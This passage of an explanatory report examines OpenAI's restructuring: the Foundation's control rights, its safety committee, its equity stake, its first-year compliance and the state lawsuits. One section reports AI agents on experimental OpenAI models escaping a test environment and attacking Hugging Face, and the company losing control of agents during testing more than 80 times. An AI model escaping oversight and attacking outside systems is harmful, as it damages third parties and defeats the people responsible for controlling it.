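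The PBC's board had eight members at closing, so the other stockholders could remove two in a year. They could not choose the replacements, so this power is more useful for intimidating a director than for taking over the board. A director who wanted to delay a profitable product would still have reason to worry about being removed.

The company also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to vote for dismissal, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, which cites an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation could replace PBC directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive, but only if its own board was willing to confront them.

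#### Safety and security decisions

In their May letter, the campaigners had asked for a clause putting the mission first, but the states obtained one only for safety and security issues. On these issues, the PBC's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

In the case of the model whose safety staff want three more months to investigate a biological weapons risk, this means that OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary PBC, may not weigh the missed revenue target against the danger for the sake of investors' returns. They might still argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for research. The clause's scope is also uncertain, because the memorandum does not define a safety or security issue. Not for Private Gain expressed regret that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests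 could also conflict with the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC must sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The memorandum bases the committee's authority on a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when the agreements took effect.

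Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. He sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend all PBC board meetings. The other three members at closing, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, were also PBC directors. 80,000 Hours noted that the committee had no permanent staff. The PBC must supply the Foundation with the employees, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. The SSC could therefore use PBC employees, but they would be overseeing their own employer.

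#### Who sits on the two boards

Every Foundation director except Kolter joined the PBC's board, partly to avoid "fragmented governance," according to OpenAI. The agreements require that, within one year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. California's text specifies a "current" nonprofit director, so OpenAI could comply by moving someone off the PBC's board, without recruiting the safety expert the campaigners wanted. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

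Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that test. Obsolete noted that the businesses of Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. If those ties counted against them, only four of the eight directors would be independent, one short of a majority, because Altman is an employee and doesn't qualify either.

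#### The Charter and AGI

California's memorandum requires less of OpenAI on the Charter than some campaigners said. Under it, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not for Private Gain took this to mean that the PBC must adopt the Charter, and concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary partly supports that reading, because it describes the PBC as using the Charter's principles. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter a key concession.

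But publishing principles is a much smaller obligation than giving up a race, and the Charter always left OpenAI to decide when its promise applied. The promise is not in the PBC's certificate, and the campaigners acknowledged that it would have to be there to bind the company legally. The states could use the Charter to judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, but they would struggle to force OpenAI to help a competitor.

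The campaigners lost outright on AGI. The PBC can sell it like any other product, and the Foundation can no longer reserve it for public benefit simply because it is AGI, though the SSC can still act on safety grounds. Microsoft, which also had the power to block the restructuring, agreed to it in exchange for a stake worth about $135 billion and new partnership terms. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI and last until 2032.

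#### What the states can monitor

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of an ordinary PBC. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter.

The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the state time to negotiate or go to court, but not an automatic veto.

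### The Foundation's stake and warrant

In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money. The Foundation eventually received 26%, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion.

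Much of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation. At $500 billion, a 19% stake would have been worth about $96 billion and a 9% stake about $44 billion. The larger percentage therefore added between $34 billion and $86 billion, depending on which valuation the January figure assumed.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays only if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the further the price exceeds that level. A tenfold rise would require average growth of about 16.6% a year and, if the company issued no new shares, would make it worth $5 trillion. The Information, as cited in Obsolete, reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at that valuation. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant would provide, so outsiders could not calculate its value.

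Whether this was a fair exchange for the old rights depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If profits never reached the caps, the nonprofit would have had only its ordinary stake, reportedly about 2% in 2023, so 26% is far better. The old terms would have been better if AGI made OpenAI enormously valuable. Lovely cites a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit most of it. Under the October stakes with no further dilution, Microsoft would have about $8.3 trillion and the Foundation about $8 trillion, not counting the warrant.

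Such a scenario is highly speculative, but OpenAI designed the caps for it. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to advise it on the transaction, so the terms received some independent scrutiny. Not for Private Gain said it could not fully assess the terms without details of the warrant and the latest caps. It also warned that a reward for a tenfold rise within 15 years could bias the SSC toward releasing models quickly.

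### Reactions

OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Jennings said it prioritized safety and security, and warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

Not for Private Gain described the outcome as "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It valued the safety powers most. In a September 2026 update, Not for Private Gain (2026) was harsher, calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public". Public Citizen had rejected the deal on the day it closed, calling it "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit. The Midas Project focused on the removal of the profit caps and wrote that OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in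 history".

Critics who considered the Foundation's control illusory pointed mainly to the overlap between the boards. Page Hedley, an organiser of the open letter, said this overlap significantly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors, since nearly the same people would be judging themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He noted that the Foundation's directors still had a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce.

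An expert witness at the 2026 Musk trial testified that most of the nonprofits he had examined had less control over their for-profit subsidiaries than OpenAI's did, according to Local News Matters. This is some evidence that the Foundation's legal powers are substantial by the standards of other nonprofits. It does not address Hedley's objection that the people holding those powers had little reason to use them against a company they also directed.

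## What happened in the first year under the agreements?

When the restructuring closed, Not for Private Gain set five tests for OpenAI over the following year: whether directors on both boards took their separate loyalties seriously, whether the nonprofit appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it appointed its own independent chief executive, whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had full-time staff and outside experts, and whether OpenAI told the public more. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had clearly met only one of these tests, the appointment of a new director.

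In September 2026 the campaigners at Not for Private Gain also reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the agreements. They judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed it was meeting eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. They suspected breaches of three: to consider only the mission on safety issues, to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources, and to keep an independent majority on the PBC's board. OpenAI had partly met one other commitment, still had time to meet two, and had disclosed too little about the last for outsiders to judge.

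### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation appointed the new director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026. He works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and led OpenAI's research on it from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

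Christiano has the expertise the campaigners had asked for, and OpenAI appointed him seven weeks before its deadline for having a second director who served only the nonprofit. He might not count under a literal reading of California's agreement, because it refers to a "current" director and he was not on the board when the state signed. But a state that wanted more independent oversight would have little reason to object. In his government job, though, he has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

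The two boards still overlap, with nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also on the PBC's board. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both companies are OpenAI customers. Not for Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Vélez, Vince, Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Excluding directors with such ties would leave only three independent directors among the nine, compared with four of the PBC's eight at closing. The PBC's board itself decides which directors are independent, and by September it had not explained its standard.

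The trial of Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit produced more evidence of conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, collects much of it:

- Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Some $1.7 billion of this was in Helion, a fusion energy company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI power.
- Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo owned stakes in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreements.
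- Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

The Report Card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", which goes beyond the evidence. A company can legitimately do business with a firm in which a director has a stake, for example if directors without a stake approve the deal knowing all the facts. To show wrongdoing, critics would need evidence about who took part in the decisions or whether the terms were unfair to OpenAI. But the holdings make the campaigners' first test harder to pass, because directors who already have to separate their duties to the mission from their duties to stockholders may also have their own financial interests to consider.

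The California coalition EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote the Report Card, which refers to "our" May 2026 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties to semiconductor* that the coalition had asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract. The coalition had more than 60 member organisations, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

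### The Foundation's staff and the SSC

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, announced the heads of its work on disease, AI resilience and civil society, along with a finance chief and a director of operations. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the AI resilience work. Taylor wrote that the board was also looking for an executive director, but it had not appointed one by September.

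None of these jobs involved supervising the PBC, and Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the SSC had any dedicated staff. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit employed people to do AI safety research, he replied that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit can supervise a research laboratory without having its own. Christiano's appointment gave the SSC another expert, but its part-time directors still need staff who can check what the company tells them.

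The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is the trial testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had held up a model without resistance from the company. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath and his account was specific. It leaves open how long the delays lasted and what prompted them. Some may have come before the agreements, since the committee was already working in 2024.

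### What OpenAI disclosed

By early September 2026, the PBC had not published an annual report on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October, and it is unclear whether the company met that date. Not for Private Gain called for the report to explain which decisions OpenAI treats as safety and security issues, because the SSC's approval right depends on that classification.

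In November 2025 the campaigners asked for immediate disclosure of the terms of the Foundation's warrant, any unpublished documents on the SSC's authority (including the September 2024 resolution), and OpenAI's plans for carrying out the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment. Ten months later they were still asking for the resolution and the plans. They also had no access to the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or the one that requires the PBC to supply the nonprofit with staff and services.

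The Foundation's tax filing valued its warrant for further OpenAI shares at about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A valuation of this kind depends on assumptions about how fast the company will grow. Outsiders cannot work out from it how many shares the Foundation would receive at a given price, which they would need to know to compare the warrant with the old profit caps.

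OpenAI's published safety rules were also out of date. The company uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. It had last revised the framework in April 2025, so the document did not mention the SSC's power under the agreements to halt a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework.

### Checking the Report Card

Some of the Report Card's charges do not match the documents. The Report Card says California's agreement requires the Foundation "to properly staff and resource" the SSC, but the memorandum the California Attorney General signed sets out the committee's authority without mentioning its staff. The Foundation could staff the SSC under its general right to the PBC's people and resources. If it doesn't, its directors may be neglecting their duty to the mission, but they are not violating a staffing requirement.

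The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, but this confuses OpenAI's legal purpose with the mission description in its tax filing. American charities file such a description each year, and OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its own. California's agreement did not change the legal purpose, which is in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. When campaigners quoted that purpose in April 2025, before the restructuring, it was already to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The edit to the tax filing may reflect how OpenAI wants to present itself, but it removed no legal duty.

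A third claim in the Report Card is that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. The Report Card's longer account spreads the closures over roughly two years, so at least some came before the restructuring. These errors weaken its case on safety, but its count of directors who sit on both boards is correct.

### The Hugging Face attack and the states' response

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

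It is not publicly known whether the SSC did anything to prevent the attack, or whether anyone had told it about earlier problems. Not for Private Gain noted that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. This was a safety decision, so under the agreements only the mission should have counted. The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped because the models were still in testing. But its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests if it had known of the danger. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

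Bonta opened his own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. He sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

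Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by sending little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Other laboratories did report similar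 incidents that summer, which supports part of his answer but does not explain the gap between 80 incidents and 27.

The lawsuit rests on California's public-nuisance law and its unfair-competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither law is specific to charities, and the state could bring such claims against any company. At the start of the complaint, Bonta bases his case on OpenAI's testing and public statements rather than on its promises in the October 2025 agreement. One possible reason is that the agreement's safety clause governs what directors may consider, so a breach is hard to prove without internal records, while the state can show that a public statement was misleading without knowing what the board discussed.

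Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced. He is also seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair-competition law. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more to the company. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the order could bind the nonprofit as well as the business it controls.

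Delaware has not gone as far. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware law governs the Foundation directors' duties, so the inquiry could lead to a charity case. But a subpoena only gathers evidence and does not itself accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreements.

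### The Foundation's assets and grants

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with assets of about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. According to Slashdot's extract from the New York Times report, $140.2 billion of this was OpenAI equity and the rest was rights to further shares. The stake has probably gained value since. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and Not for Private Gain estimated that the Foundation's equity was worth about $190 billion, even if new shares had reduced its holding from 26% to 22.3%.

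Grants have grown quickly from a very low base. OpenAI's annual tax filings, on *Form 990*, listed $2.6 million in grants under its main programme for 2023 and $7.6 million for 2024. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Taylor promised in March 2026 that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported that by early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

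A billion dollars is only 0.6% of $167 billion. Not for Private Gain pointed out that a private foundation would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion here. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that this rule does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. The comparison is also somewhat harsh on a new organisation whose wealth is almost entirely in shares of an unlisted company. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the Foundation has little time to prepare society for it.

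The campaigners also questioned who benefits from the grants. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing company money. If the PBC would otherwise have paid OpenAI's share, the Foundation was saving it money.

### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* put the company's possible value at nearly $1 trillion. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

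A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock, and the company could not weaken that stock's rights without the Foundation's written consent. The SSC's approval right comes from a separate contract. The PBC must promptly send California any material amendment to that contract, and the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that both sets of rights would remain in force after the listing.

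The greater risk is gradual dilution. If the Foundation's holding has fallen from 26% to 22.3%, it now needs allies with just over 11% of the shares, instead of just over 7%, to stop other stockholders from removing a PBC director. Selling new shares in a listing would raise that figure further. The list of actions that require the Foundation's consent does not include selling ordinary shares that carry no vote on appointing directors. The board has also grown from eight directors to nine, which raises the number of directors that other stockholders can remove in a year from two to three.

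A listing could also help OpenAI's critics. The company would have to describe the Foundation's rights and its directors' business dealings to prospective investors, which might reveal more than it has told the public. Shareholders would also need only $2 million worth of shares to sue over how the PBC balances profit against its mission, down from $20 billion worth if the company were valued at $1 trillion. But investors who wanted higher profits could use the same right to sue.
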